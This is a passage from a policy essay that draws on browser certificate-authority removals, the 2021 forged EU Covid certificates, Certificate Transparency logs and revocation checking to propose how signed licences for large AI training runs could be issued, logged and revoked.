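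The next major removal was of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities. In March 2017 Google engineers reported that it had let partner companies issue certificates without proper oversight. They put the number of doubtful certificates at 30,000 or more, which Symantec called exaggerated, admitting to 127. Removing Symantec immediately would have blocked a large part of the secure web, so Google did it in stages. In April 2018 Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, and in October 2018, 19 months after the first proposal, it stopped accepting the rest from Symantec's old systems. Meanwhile Symantec had sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, which replaced customers' certificates with acceptable ones.

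Entrust lost its place for repeated smaller failures. In June 2024 Google cited six years of compliance problems and unkept promises to improve, and announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November. The final cut-off was 11 November, and certificates issued by then kept working until they expired. Website certificates could last no more than 398 days at the time, so the last of these expired by mid-December 2025. Google used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary in 2025, announcing the decision at the end of May and setting the cut-off at 31 July.

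A cut-off date protects websites that did nothing wrong, but the browser needs a reliable way to tell when the authority signed each certificate. The authority itself fills in the start date on the certificate. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, was caught in 2016 backdating certificates to get round a ban on an outdated hash function. For Entrust and the 2025 removals, Chrome therefore used the time when an independent public log first recorded the certificate.

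The five removals, from DigiNotar to Netlock, suggest that the kind of failure determines how browser makers remove an authority. DigiNotar could not tell which of its signatures were false, so all of them were suspect and the browser makers had to act at once. Entrust's certificates mostly identified the right websites, so an orderly exit put few people at risk. Size also matters, and Symantec got by far the longest timetable, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to its size, because Google was also rejecting Symantec's existing certificates and had to allow time to replace them.

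### Cut-off dates for training licences

Under the DigiNotar rule, if someone steals an AI authority's signing key, operators should stop accepting everything signed with that key until the authority has confirmed each licence by another route. With a few dozen licences, confirming them all could take a day or two. Operators should also accept an authority's signature only for companies or data centers in its own jurisdiction, as border systems do with passports. Someone who stole a small country's key then couldn't use it to license training runs outside that country's jurisdiction.

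The Entrust method would be riskier for removing a careless or corrupt licensing authority than it was on the web. Entrust had 137 days between the announcement and the cut-off. At the rate in the earlier example, 100,000 chips reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so a company could complete four such licensed runs in succession in that time. An authority facing removal would also have a reason to sign as many licences as possible before the cut-off. The cut-off for new AI licences should therefore take effect on the day it is announced.

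Existing licences need separate treatment. Letting them run to their end dates would be fair to honest holders, but it would also protect any company that had bribed the authority. Browser makers have little choice but to use a general rule, because a large certificate authority has far too many certificates for anyone to check again one by one. An AI regulator with 12 live licences to consider can have a second authority review each file, let the sound ones continue and stop the others. (Good lists of issuers would still not have caught the false Covid certificates that health workers signed with genuine keys.)

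Website owners who used Entrust could buy a certificate from a competitor the same day. But if each AI authority can license only the companies in its own jurisdiction, a company whose authority is removed has nowhere else to apply. Any removal procedure should therefore name a substitute issuer in advance. Otherwise, removing an authority would punish every AI company in the country for the regulator's failings, and other governments would be slower to remove it.

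### One issuer, many issuers, or many under one body

**A single international issuer** would make the operator's task easiest, because every operator would need only one root key. No company could shop around for a lenient authority. The issuer would also know the total compute it had licensed, which separate national offices could learn only by sharing their files. This is the strongest argument for a single issuer, and it would matter most if one badly supervised run could do harm worldwide. But no one could replace the issuer if it failed. A stolen key would put every licence in doubt, and an operator that lost confidence in the issuer would have no other authority to turn to. A single issuer would also decide which companies in every country could build the most capable models. Governments that guard their own AI industries would probably, and with some reason, refuse to hand that decision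 to an office they don't control.

**National issuers that recognise one another** could start work soonest, because they need no new treaty organisation. Two governments that trust each other's reviews can begin, and others can join later. Each keeps the right to stop recognising a partner, as each state does with passport roots. If ten countries licensed large runs, they would have only 90 decisions to make about whether one should accept another's licences. A government that wanted to avoid these decisions could require a licence from its own authority for every run on its territory. That would give it full control, but a company training in three countries would have to go through three reviews and show its plans to three governments. Mutual recognition avoids that duplication but exposes each country to the most lenient authority on its list. A government may also be reluctant, for reasons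 unrelated to AI, to stop recognising an ally.

**National issuers certified by an international body** would keep licensing decisions within each country, while the international body judged how well each issuer made them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies, against minimum standards of oversight. Member states would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also deny those jurisdictions inputs such as specialised chips. The idea comes partly from ICAO's safety audits, in which ICAO examines a state's aviation regulator and leaves that regulator to license the airlines.

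For training licences, the international body would sign a certificate for each national authority that passed its audit, and operators would need only the body's root key. The case for this arrangement is strong because it requires less of governments than a single issuer would and still gives them a common standard. An auditor can also study ten authorities in far more depth than it could every applicant. The weakness is that two offices can fail instead of one. The national authority may approve a bad run, and the international body may keep certifying that authority for political reasons after its failures are known.

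Certification looks the best of the three options if governments are prepared to let the certifying body withdraw a certificate. If they are not, certification would do no more than a directory like ICAO's, despite its name. Mutual recognition would then be the more honest choice, because each government would know that it had to make its own judgement.

### Removing a major power's authority

In aviation, one state can penalise another's regulator without stopping all flights between them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's safety standards. It kept India on its lower rating from January 2014 to April 2015, and Mexico from May 2021 to September 2023. Airlines from a downgraded country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. This works much like a browser's cut-off date, and it gives the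 government a reason to fix its regulator. But the FAA's leverage came from access to the American market, and no other country has comparable leverage over the United States.

Other countries have overruled the FAA on a single product. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the FAA did, and European regulators later carried out their own review before letting it fly again. They continued to accept the FAA's approval of other aircraft. Governments could treat AI licences the same way by refusing one doubtful licence from a major power, or by recognising that power's licences only for training runs below a certain amount of compute. Either step is easier to take, and to reverse, than ceasing to recognise the licensing authority altogether.

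The web offers a closer precedent for rejecting a whole authority. In 2015 Google and Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from CNNIC, the Chinese government's internet registry, after a company that CNNIC had authorised to sign certificates issued false ones for Google's sites. CNNIC protested, but the decision stood. Google and Mozilla could do this partly because relatively few websites depended on CNNIC, and partly because they were private organisations that didn't have to ask any government. A licensing body run by governments would have to vote on such a decision, and China or the United States would probably take part.

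Even a successful vote to remove an AI power would have limited force inside that country. When sanctions cut many Russian websites off from foreign certificate authorities in 2022, Russia set up its own national root, which Russian browsers such as Yandex's accept and the main Western browsers do not. An expelled AI power could also order its own operators to keep honouring its licences. Its companies could no longer use those licences with operators abroad, which would matter most if they depended on foreign data centers or imported chips. If the country had enough data centers and chips of its own, removal would not stop the training run, though it would serve as a warning to others and a ground for trade restrictions.

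The rules for removal therefore have to exist before anyone needs them. If removal required unanimity, every member could veto its own expulsion. The passport directory's memorandum bars members from voting on their own disputes, and an AI body could apply the same rule to removals. It could also automatically suspend an authority that refuses an audit or fails to report a stolen key, so that the other members would have to vote to restore it. A major power might refuse to join on those terms. Its partners would then have to choose between a body that includes it but can't discipline it and a smaller one that leaves out much of the world's compute.

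## Covid certificates that were false but validly signed

An operator with a good list of issuers will still accept a false licence if an issuer on that list signs it. The same problem affected the EU Digital COVID Certificate, a signed record of a vaccination, test or recovery, in October 2021. Official apps approved validly signed certificates in the names of Adolf Hitler and Mickey Mouse.

### How a phone checked a certificate

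The certificate was a QR code on paper or a phone screen. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1073* (2021) sets out the technical rules. The code held the person's name and date of birth, the details of the vaccination, test or recovery, a unique identifier, issue and expiry dates, and a digital signature. It had no photograph, so whoever scanned it also had to check an identity document.

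As with passports, each country had a root key and working keys, and it could reuse its passport root. But the QR code contained only a short label for the working key, not the key's certificate, so the phone needed to have the key already. Countries uploaded their public keys to a central server run by the Commission, called the gateway, and downloaded everyone else's for their own apps. When an app scanned a code, it used the label to find the right key, then checked the signature and the dates. This worked without an internet connection, and no server received information about where people were showing their certificates.

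A country could withdraw a working key by taking it off the list, but at first the system had no shared way to withdraw a single certificate.

The gateway opened on 1 July 2021. By October, the European Commission counted 591 million certificates and 43 connected countries and territories. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) lists 1.72 billion certificates and 62 countries by March 2022, and the December edition lists 2.2 billion and 76.

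Most countries outside the EU could join only after the Commission had decided that their certificates were equivalent to the EU's, a check that the passport directory lacks. But once a country had joined, apps in all participating countries accepted its keys, so a badly protected issuing system in one country could produce certificates that worked in all of them.

### The certificates of October 2021

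On 26 October, several people reported a QR code online that named its holder as Adolf Hitler, born on 1 January 1900. Threatpost (2021), a security news site, scanned it two days later with Verifica C19, the official Italian app, and got a green light. Germany's CovPass app accepted it too. A certificate for Mickey Mouse also had a valid signature, but one for SpongeBob SquarePants had stopped working by then.

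The Hitler certificate was apparently a sales sample. According to Republika's *Mickey Mouse and Hitler got Covid certificates following cyber attacks* (2021), someone on a hacker forum was offering valid certificates for 300 euros. When the Dutch broadcaster RTL made contact, the seller produced the Hitler certificate as proof and claimed to be able to issue certificates from France and Poland. A traveller couldn't use that certificate without matching identity papers, but one made for a paying customer would have had an ordinary name on it and looked like any other.

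Early reports blamed stolen signing keys. The Italian news agency ANSA reported on the Wednesday that several vendors were selling passes signed with a stolen key, and one analyst suggested that a database of keys had leaked. Other reports that day said the key used to sign the Hitler certificate was no longer valid. Apps still accepted the certificate on the Thursday, so either those reports were wrong or the apps had not yet updated their lists.

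The GitHub user denysvitali (2021) collected the circulating certificates in *covid-cert-analysis* and doubted that a key had leaked, because most governments probably kept their keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign files without letting the key out. More plausibly, someone had got into a system that doctors or pharmacies used to request certificates. Screenshots seemed to show a web portal that let its users choose the country, which would explain why some certificates had a North Macedonian signature but named the United Kingdom.

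Educated Guesswork's *The EU vaccine passport compromise and how to (maybe) fix it* also considered both explanations and found too little evidence at that stage to decide between them. Both analyses proposed the same test, which was to look for a validly signed certificate with an impossible date, such as one before the pandemic. That would point to a stolen key, because somebody with the key could sign anything, whereas a portal would probably refuse such a date.

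On 28 October the Commission told Threatpost that, based on the information available, nobody had obtained the signing keys. The certificates had apparently come from people with valid logins to national systems, or from someone misusing such a login. North Macedonia's health ministry said that outsiders had attacked its system and generated four false certificates. The Connexion reported that experts suspected poorly protected web portals there, and that the Macedonian portal was by then offline.

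The Commission's account fits the evidence better than key theft, but it came only two days after the first reports, while France and Poland were still investigating. It left open whether health workers had sold certificates or an outsider had used their logins. It is also unclear how many certificates the sellers made for paying customers, because only those with absurd names drew attention.

### Blocking one certificate or withdrawing a key

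The eHealth Network, through which EU countries' health authorities cooperate, agreed on the Wednesday to block two fraudulent certificates. There was no shared way to revoke them, so the verification apps had to start rejecting those two codes. Threatpost could still validate some of the false certificates the next day.

Withdrawing a signing key would have needed no new mechanism, but it would have cancelled every unexpired certificate signed with that key. One security executive told Threatpost that this could affect 278 million EU citizens. That looks too high for a single key, because each country had its own, but a large country's key could well have covered millions of people. Anyone with a printed certificate or one saved in a phone wallet would have had to get a new one, and some would have found this out only at the airport.

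North Macedonia's health ministry told citizens who had obtained an EU vaccination certificate through the national portal to generate a new one, although it had reported only four false certificates. The ministry said this would take less than a minute. Replacement was easy because the government still had the vaccination records, so nobody had to prove their vaccination again.

Educated Guesswork argues that if an attacker only had access to the issuing system, the authority can take that system offline, repair it and revoke the false certificates one by one without withdrawing the key, provided it kept a copy of everything it signed. If the attacker stole the key, the authority has to withdraw it, because the thief can otherwise keep signing certificates elsewhere, with any name and date, and the authority will have no record of them. Replacing the key doesn't stop an intruder who is still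 inside the issuing system, because the system will sign false certificates with the new key too.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/483* (2022) added shared revocation lists from late April 2022, half a year after the Hitler certificate. To revoke a certificate, a country hashed the certificate's signature and uploaded the first 128 bits of the result. It sent these entries in signed batches of at most 1,000. Each batch covered certificates with the same signing key and expiry date, so that the gateway could delete the whole batch once they expired. According to Agence Europe's *European system to identify fake EU Covid certificates*, other countries could download the lists daily and pass them to their apps. An app could still check a certificate offline, by hashing the scanned signature and looking for a match. The lists contained no names or reasons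 for revocation.

A country could revoke only the certificates it had issued. This stopped governments from cancelling the certificates of each other's citizens, but it also meant that every country relied on the issuer to acknowledge its mistakes. Countries could upload their lists of revoked certificates but did not have to, and the specifications for passing those lists on to the apps that checked certificates were not binding. A revoked certificate could therefore still be accepted in another country.

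The World Health Organization adopted the design in 2023 for a wider network of health documents. According to the European Commission's *International cooperation*, more than 80 countries take part, and the network shares only the keys that certify the issuers and no personal information. A checker can therefore still learn which authority signed a document, but not whether the vaccination took place.

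### Fraud by authorised staff

After checking with member states, the Commission reported in March 2022 that a small number of certificates had been issued fraudulently, typically by individual employees of authorised issuers. The Commission gave no count, and Agence Europe called the proportion marginal. Both descriptions cover only detected fraud. If a nurse recorded an injection that never happened, the certificate would still have a real name, a real vaccine and a correct signature.

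Even if only one certificate in 100,000 was false, there were about 17,000 false ones by March 2022. Educated Guesswork points out that such a system can work despite a modest amount of fraud, partly because vaccination does not give perfect protection. A licensing system for AI can tolerate much less, since one false licence could allow a training run that the issuer would have refused on safety grounds.

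Fraud by a single employee was hard to prevent because European countries issued about 80 certificates a second in the eight months to March 2022. Nobody could have checked each one again, so the software had to sign whatever an authorised user entered. The signature proved that a national issuing system had produced the certificate, but not that the person had been to a clinic.

Faulty software can also lead to false certificates, even if no employee is dishonest. NCSC's *SwissCovid Public Security Test Current Findings* (2022), the log of a public security test in Switzerland, includes a report from May 2021 headed "signing of arbitrary inputs". Judging by that heading, the worry was that the system would sign data it should have rejected. An attacker who finds such a weakness can get false data signed without stealing the key. A valid signature on an AI licence would therefore not prove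 that an official had even seen the application.

### An issuer that signs once a week

An authority that grants 50 AI licences a year signs about one a week, so it can take precautions that would have brought the Covid system to a halt.

The EU rules "highly encouraged" storing signing keys in hardware security modules but did not require it. A module prevents a key from being copied, but it will still sign for anyone who controls the system connected to it, so it offers little protection against the kind of misuse the Commission described. The gateway used a stronger method for the rare task of signing the list of national root keys, keeping the key for it offline. An AI authority could sign every licence that way. An official would carry the approved text to a machine with no network connection, so an intruder with a stolen login could not obtain a signature remotely. This might delay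 a licence by a day, which matters little for a training run that takes a month.

The fraud that the Commission described was possible because one employee could issue a certificate alone. Requiring two officials to approve each licence would make such fraud harder. If 2% of officials would take a bribe, two picked independently at random would both be corrupt one time in 2,500. In practice the risk is higher, because an applicant will look for the officials most likely to agree, and two people in one office may have the same boss pressing them to approve. The second approver should therefore come from another office, and the applicant should not know in advance who it will be.

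The authority should also build this rule into the signing process, because an intruder who takes over the portal can switch off a rule that exists only in the portal's software. It is safer to split the secret key so that two officials' devices must each contribute to the signature. Each official should read the licence on their own device before approving it, because a hijacked portal could display one compute cap and submit another for signature.

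The EU rules recommended changing signing keys regularly, so that withdrawing one would cancel fewer certificates. Cancelling an AI licence would cost far more than cancelling a Covid certificate. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a company renting 100,000 chips would lose $4.8 million each day they stood idle. If one key had signed 12 licences for runs of that size, withdrawing it could cost the holders up to $58 million a day together. Using a separate key for each licence would avoid this combined loss only if a thief could not take all the keys at once, and 12 keys stored in one device behind one portal are about as exposed as a single key.

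With so few licences, the authority could also publish a list of all the valid ones. Educated Guesswork rejected this for Covid certificates because the list would be too large to send to every phone. At 16 bytes for each hash, one certificate for each of Poland's nearly 40 million people would take up about 640 megabytes. Fifty licences would take up 800 bytes. If operators refused any licence missing from the list, a thief with the signing key would also have to get the false licence onto the list, which other officials could control with a different key. The list would still include any false licence that a corrupt official had put through the normal procedure, and only someone who knew enough about the applicant to question it would notice.

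## Public logs that expose wrongly issued certificates

People outside an issuing authority can spot a false licence only if they can see what the authority has signed. Engineers made this possible for website certificates after the DigiNotar break-in by introducing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list certificates as authorities issue them. A website's owner can search the logs for the site's name and find any certificates they never requested.

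### From the authority to the browser

Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends several logs a draft containing a marker that makes browsers reject it. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits the log's operator to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours according to the Certificate Transparency website. The authority copies the receipts into the final certificate and signs it. The draft is necessary because the receipts have to be inside the certificate, and a log can't give a receipt for something it hasn't received.

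Browsers enforce the system by checking the receipts. The *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two receipts for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and three for a longer one. At least two must come from logs run by different organisations. Chrome rejects a certificate that lacks these receipts, even if the authority's signature is valid.

Some authorities still issued unlogged certificates for other software. DigiCert, a large authority, let customers opt out of logging until June 2026, according to its *Logging public TLS SSL certificates in to public CT logs*. It ended the option because Google now requires the authorities that Chrome accepts to log every website certificate. The rule does not cover other authorities.

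### A tree of hashes

A log is of little use if its operator can quietly delete entries. To expose deletions, the log's software arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling explain in *RFC 9162*. If a log has eight entries, the software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the last two steps until one hash, called the tree head, is left.

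```
                       head
              /                  \
          h1-4                    h5-8
         /    \                  /    \
      h1-2    h3-4            h5-6    h7-8
      /  \    /  \            /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4          h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h3 is the hash of entry 3, and h3-4 is the hash of h3 and h4 joined. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the head. The organisation running the log signs each new head and publishes it with the number of entries.

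To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the software supplies the hashes h4, h1-2 and h5-8. The checker hashes entry 3 to get h3 and combines it with h4 to get h3-4. It then combines h1-2 with h3-4 to get h1-4, and h1-4 with h5-8 to get a head. If this matches the signed head, entry 3 is in the log, because a different entry would have produced a different head. The checker doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

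Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this proof. A log of n entries needs at most log2(n) hashes, rounded up, so a log of a million entries needs at most 20. At 32 bytes per hash, that is at most 640 bytes.

A different proof shows that nobody has changed or removed earlier entries. Suppose a reader saved the head when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and its software supplies h1-4, h5-6 and h7-8. The reader hashes h1-4 together with h5-6 and should get the saved head. The reader then hashes h5-6 with h7-8 to get h5-8, hashes h1-4 with h5-8, and should get the new head. If someone had altered entry 2 after the reader saved the first head, no set of hashes could satisfy both checks. For a million entries, this proof takes at most 21 hashes.

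Readers can check that a log has not changed or removed old entries only if they have kept an earlier tree head, the signed hash that summarises the log's contents at one point in time. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* therefore advises readers to store the tree heads they see, and log operators to share theirs widely.

### False entries and double logs

The tree protects the record, but a false certificate can enter the log as easily as a correctly issued one. Laurie and colleagues state that logs neither prevent nor detect misissuance, and that detection depends on website owners and others reading the entries. A false certificate works as soon as it has its receipts, but even attentive readers may not see it for up to 48 hours, because a log usually has 24 hours to add it and may then serve a head that is a day old.

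A dishonest organisation could also keep two versions of its log, showing the false certificate to the victim's browser and hiding it from the website's owner. Each version would pass both proofs. The two readers can detect the deception by comparing heads, which engineers call "gossip", because two signed heads for the same number of entries should be identical. Once the versions differ, no proof can connect them again, so the organisation has to keep the two readers from comparing heads for as long as the log exists.

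Chrome's requirement that receipts come from different organisations also helps, since an authority would need at least two of them to collude. Hardenize's *Chrome removes One Google Log requirement from CT policy* describes a further check, in which auditors confirm that the logs contain certificates seen in use.

### The Google certificates of 2015

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. It was an "extended validation" certificate, for which the authority is supposed to verify the company's legal identity. Since January, Chrome had required certificates of this type to be logged, and Google found the entry in the logs. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced the discovery in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* on 18 September. The certificate was valid for only one day, so it had expired before the public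 warning.

Symantec attributed the certificate to product testing. Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) describes an audit of more than 100,000 test certificates, which found 23 improper ones, six of them for Google. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reports that Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec investigated again and found another 164, covering 76 domains, plus about 2,500 for domains that nobody had registered. (Google gives 2,458 and Symantec 2,548, so one of them probably swapped two digits.)

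Mozilla's *Issue D* dates the practice from April 2009 to September 2015, when the Google certificate exposed it. For most of that time, browsers did not require logging, and in 2015 they still did not require it for ordinary certificates, so website owners had no complete record to search. Some of the improper certificates were in the logs, but apparently nobody looked for them until the first discovery prompted a search. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

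### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites for millions of devices. Fina, a small Croatian certificate authority, issued a certificate for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission in February 2024, and eleven more by August 2025. Fina entered them in the public logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists no outside report before a forum post of 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first certificate was issued.

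Most of the certificates did not stay valid for long. Fina had revoked nine of the twelve before that post, five of them within about half an hour of issue. Its staff kept making new ones, so they were probably just revoking certificates after tests, without realising that the address belonged to someone else. Of the three still valid in September, the oldest lasted 103 days.

Cloudflare was well placed to notice the faulty certificates, because it runs logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. It identified three failures of its own. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Its filters were inadequate, and it had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review by hand. Because so many alerts were irrelevant, it had not turned them on for all its domains. After outsiders noticed the problem, Cloudflare's staff mishandled two private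 reports before Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, raised the matter on a public mailing list on 3 September. Cloudflare responded that day. By the next day, other readers had searched the logs and found more faulty Fina certificates, including one for an address that apparently belongs to Oracle.

Cloudflare says the detection was lucky. Most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not check for log receipts, so any that trusted Fina as an issuer would have accepted its certificates even if they had not been logged. Microsoft trusted Fina, but Chrome, Mozilla and Apple did not. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on certificate policy, counts only about 201 live Fina certificates and argues that auditors should also have caught the problem. In iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*, a Fina spokesperson blames an address entered wrongly during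 internal tests and says that Fina destroyed the secret keys immediately. Cloudflare saw no evidence of misuse but could not verify this.

The two cases show that publication alone is not enough. Cloudflare had access to the log entries for a year and a half but had no working process for turning them into a warning. We can't tell from two cases how often watchers succeed, because nobody knows how many false certificates remain unnoticed in the logs.

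### Who would run a log of training licences

Laurie and colleagues note that a log can hold any kind of data, so logging training licences would need no new technology. An authority that granted 50 a year would have 500 entries after a decade. A watcher could download them all and recompute the tree in a fraction of a second, so short proofs would matter little. The signed heads would still matter, because a reader who had saved one could prove that somebody had later removed an entry.

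An authority should not run the only log of its own licences. One possible arrangement is five logs, one run by the international body and the others by institutions in four countries, including the main AI rivals. Operators would refuse any licence without receipts from logs in at least two countries. The authority would then need help from two organisations, one of them abroad, to hide a licence. Requiring all five receipts would make collusion harder still, but any one government could then block a competitor's licence by refusing to log it. AI logs would need a rule like Mozilla's, which prevents similar refusals by requiring web logs to accept every root that Mozilla accepts for websites (Wilson, 2025, *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy*).

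The logs should also run different software. When Chrome began accepting logs with a new design, it still required one receipt from a log of the older design, partly in case several new logs failed at once, as DeBlasio (2025) recalls in *Discussion*.

Governments would have a strong motive to keep two versions of a log, one for their own operators and one for foreigners. As a defence, each week every operator and every watching government could publish the latest head it has seen. This would be easy because a head is only 32 bytes.

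A log of licences could also give earlier warning than the web's logs do. Website owners want certificates within seconds, so browsers accept a promise that the certificate will be logged later. A company planning a training run can wait. Operators could demand proof that the licence is already in the log, and refuse to start the run until the entry has been public for seven days, which would give watchers time to object before the run began. Without that delay, a problem detected as quickly as the one in 2015 could come to light four days into the run, when 100,000 chips would have done about 14% of the 29-day run in the earlier example.

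Chrome stops requiring receipts if its list of logs is more than 70 days old, so that outdated browsers keep working. Operators' software should also be stricter than this, and an operator with an outdated list should update it before accepting a licence. These checks would not expose a training run if the government had ordered operators to accept an unlogged licence, for example for a military model. Discovering such a run would require other evidence, such as an inspection of the data center.

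### Who would watch

On the web, a domain's owner can spot a wrongly issued certificate in a public log because it knows which certificates it requested. But a company that bribes an official for a training licence won't report that the licence was wrongly issued, so someone else has to judge whether the authority should have granted it.

| Fault | Who is best placed to notice | What the entry must reveal |
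|---|---|---|
| A thief signed the licence with the authority's key | The authority, which has no matching file | Hash or serial number |
| Someone obtained the licence in the name of a company that never applied | That company | Holder |
| The cap or dates exceed what the authority may grant | Anyone | Issuer, cap and dates |
| The holder could not plausibly carry out such a run | Rival developers and governments | Holder, cap and dates |
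| The authority skipped a review or accepted false papers | The international body | A reference to the full application, which it can inspect |

Rival developers know which companies have the staff and money for a large run, but they also have a commercial reason to object to valid licences. A rival state may have better information but prefer to keep quiet to protect its source, and other governments may dismiss its accusations as political. The international body could inspect the application but might hesitate to accuse a powerful member. Having all of them watch the log is useful because their biases differ.

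Each authority would issue about one licence a week, so staff could read every entry, which Cloudflare could not do with its certificates. The international body should assign someone to review each licence within the seven days and publish a signed result. It should also require one office to answer complaints by a deadline, so that correct warnings do not get lost, as the first two to Cloudflare did.

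Publishing licences could also help dishonest applicants. Unmitigated Risk warns that attackers can search the public logs of web certificates for careless certificate authorities, and an AI company could search published licences for a lenient licensing office in the same way. But other governments could also notice the leniency and stop accepting that office's licences.

### Whether a log of hashes is enough

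A readable log entry would reveal that a particular company is about to train a large model. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would like to know that, so a government might agree only to a log of hashes. Web certificate logs have a milder version of this problem because they reveal the names of sites that outsiders might not otherwise find.

A log of hashes hides too much to be useful to most outside watchers. Google could recognise the 2015 certificate because the entry named google.com, and Zhang could read the address 1.1.1.1. If the entries had been hashed, each would have seen only 64 meaningless characters.

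The issuing authority could still compare the hashes with its files, and a hash with no matching file would suggest that someone else had used its key. Outsiders could count the licences. An authority also couldn't secretly raise a cap after a run had exceeded it, because the altered licence would no longer match the logged hash. But these benefits would do little against a corrupt authority that logs every improper licence it grants.

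Someone could also work out a licence's contents from its hash by trying every plausible combination of details. Suppose an entry is the hash of just a holder, a cap, a site and a start date. With 200 plausible companies, 100 caps, 20 sites and 365 dates, there are 146 million combinations, and a laptop could try them all within minutes. To prevent this, the authority would have to include a long random number in each licence before hashing it, and give that number only to people entitled to read the licence.

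A better compromise is to publish the issuer, serial number, holder, cap and dates, but only hashes of the sites, conditions and application papers. The international body could inspect the originals in full. The log could give the cap as a range, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, to hide the exact size of the run, but outsiders could then check only that the range was within the authority's limits. Publishing the holder's name disadvantages the company, but without it rival developers would have almost nothing to judge. Withholding the name until the run had finished would preserve evidence for a penalty, but the model would already exist.

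## Why revoked web certificates went on being accepted

A public log can show that an authority issued a licence, but not that the licence is still in force. The same is true of web certificates. If a thief steals a website's secret key, the owner can ask the certificate authority to revoke the certificate, but browsers will accept the thief's copy until they receive notice of the revocation, and often that notice never arrived.

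### Downloaded lists and live queries

The older way to announce revocations is a certificate revocation list, a signed file with the serial numbers of all the unexpired certificates that an authority has revoked. The file also includes its issue date and the date of the next edition. A browser that opens a site is supposed to download the list named in the site's certificate, check the list's signature and look for the certificate's serial number.

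*Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, examines a list of revoked certificates that Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, published on 22 April 2026. The list had 1,562 entries, although a browser opening one site needs to check only one certificate. The next edition was due on 1 May, so a browser that kept its copy until then could miss a revocation for up to nine days. Downloading a whole list before showing a page also takes time, and browser makers were unwilling to keep users waiting.

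The newer method, the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), checks a single certificate. The browser sends the certificate's serial number to the authority, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small, but the browser has to wait for it. In 2012 the median wait was about 300 milliseconds and the mean nearly a second, according to *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on ImperialViolet, the blog of Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome.

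OCSP also requires the authority's servers to be working whenever anybody opens a site. Let's Encrypt handled about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at its peak in early 2025 (Aas, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, 2025). Each request revealed to the authority which site someone at a particular internet address was visiting. Aas gives this privacy risk as the main reason Let's Encrypt shut the service down on 6 August 2025. An authority that chose not to keep these records might still store some by accident, or a court might order it to collect them.

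Despite these drawbacks, the answer was not always up to date. Authorities prepare OCSP answers in advance, and APNIC reproduces one from Let's Encrypt that a browser could reuse for a week. An answer of "good" means only that the authority has not revoked a certificate with that serial number, not that it issued the certificate.

### Accepting when no answer comes

A browser that asks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no answer must either accept the certificate, which engineers call "soft-fail", or reject it, which they call "hard-fail". In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Queries can fail for innocent reasons, and rejecting the certificate each time would make many sound websites unreachable. Hotel wifi was a particular problem because the login page often needs a certificate, but the network blocks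 all other traffic, including the query, until the guest has logged in. If all browsers used hard-fail, an attacker could also take thousands of websites offline by overloading one certificate authority's OCSP server, which answers these queries.

Browsers check whether a certificate has been revoked by sending an OCSP query, and accepting the certificate when no answer comes back defeats the check. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker has to intercept the traffic between the victim and the real website, for example by running a false wifi hotspot or controlling a country's internet cables. An attacker in that position can usually block the OCSP query too, so the browser gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", because it works only when nobody is attacking. Chrome stopped making these queries for most certificates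 in 2012.

ImperialViolet makes an exception for signed software. Someone who emails a malicious program usually doesn't control the recipient's internet connection, so they can't block the revocation query. Checking is therefore useful even under soft-fail, where the computer accepts the program if no answer comes. Whether soft-fail works depends on who can block the query, which is different for a data center than for a hotel guest.

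### Measurements after Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used OpenSSL software that let outsiders read parts of a server's memory, including its secret keys. Owners of affected sites could not tell whether anyone had taken their keys, so the safe course was to replace their certificates and revoke the old ones. *RITM* (2016) examined 254 revocation lists and found that revocations peaked on 16 and 17 April. *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (2025) cites Cloudflare's estimate that the growth of these lists added $400,000 a month to one certificate authority's bandwidth costs.

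Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) studied site owners, authorities and browsers together in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*. In 74 scans of the internet's whole main address space, made between October 2013 and March 2015, they found about 5.1 million valid website certificates. They downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months. They also built 244 test sites, with different kinds of revoked certificates and different failures of the checking service, and opened them in 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

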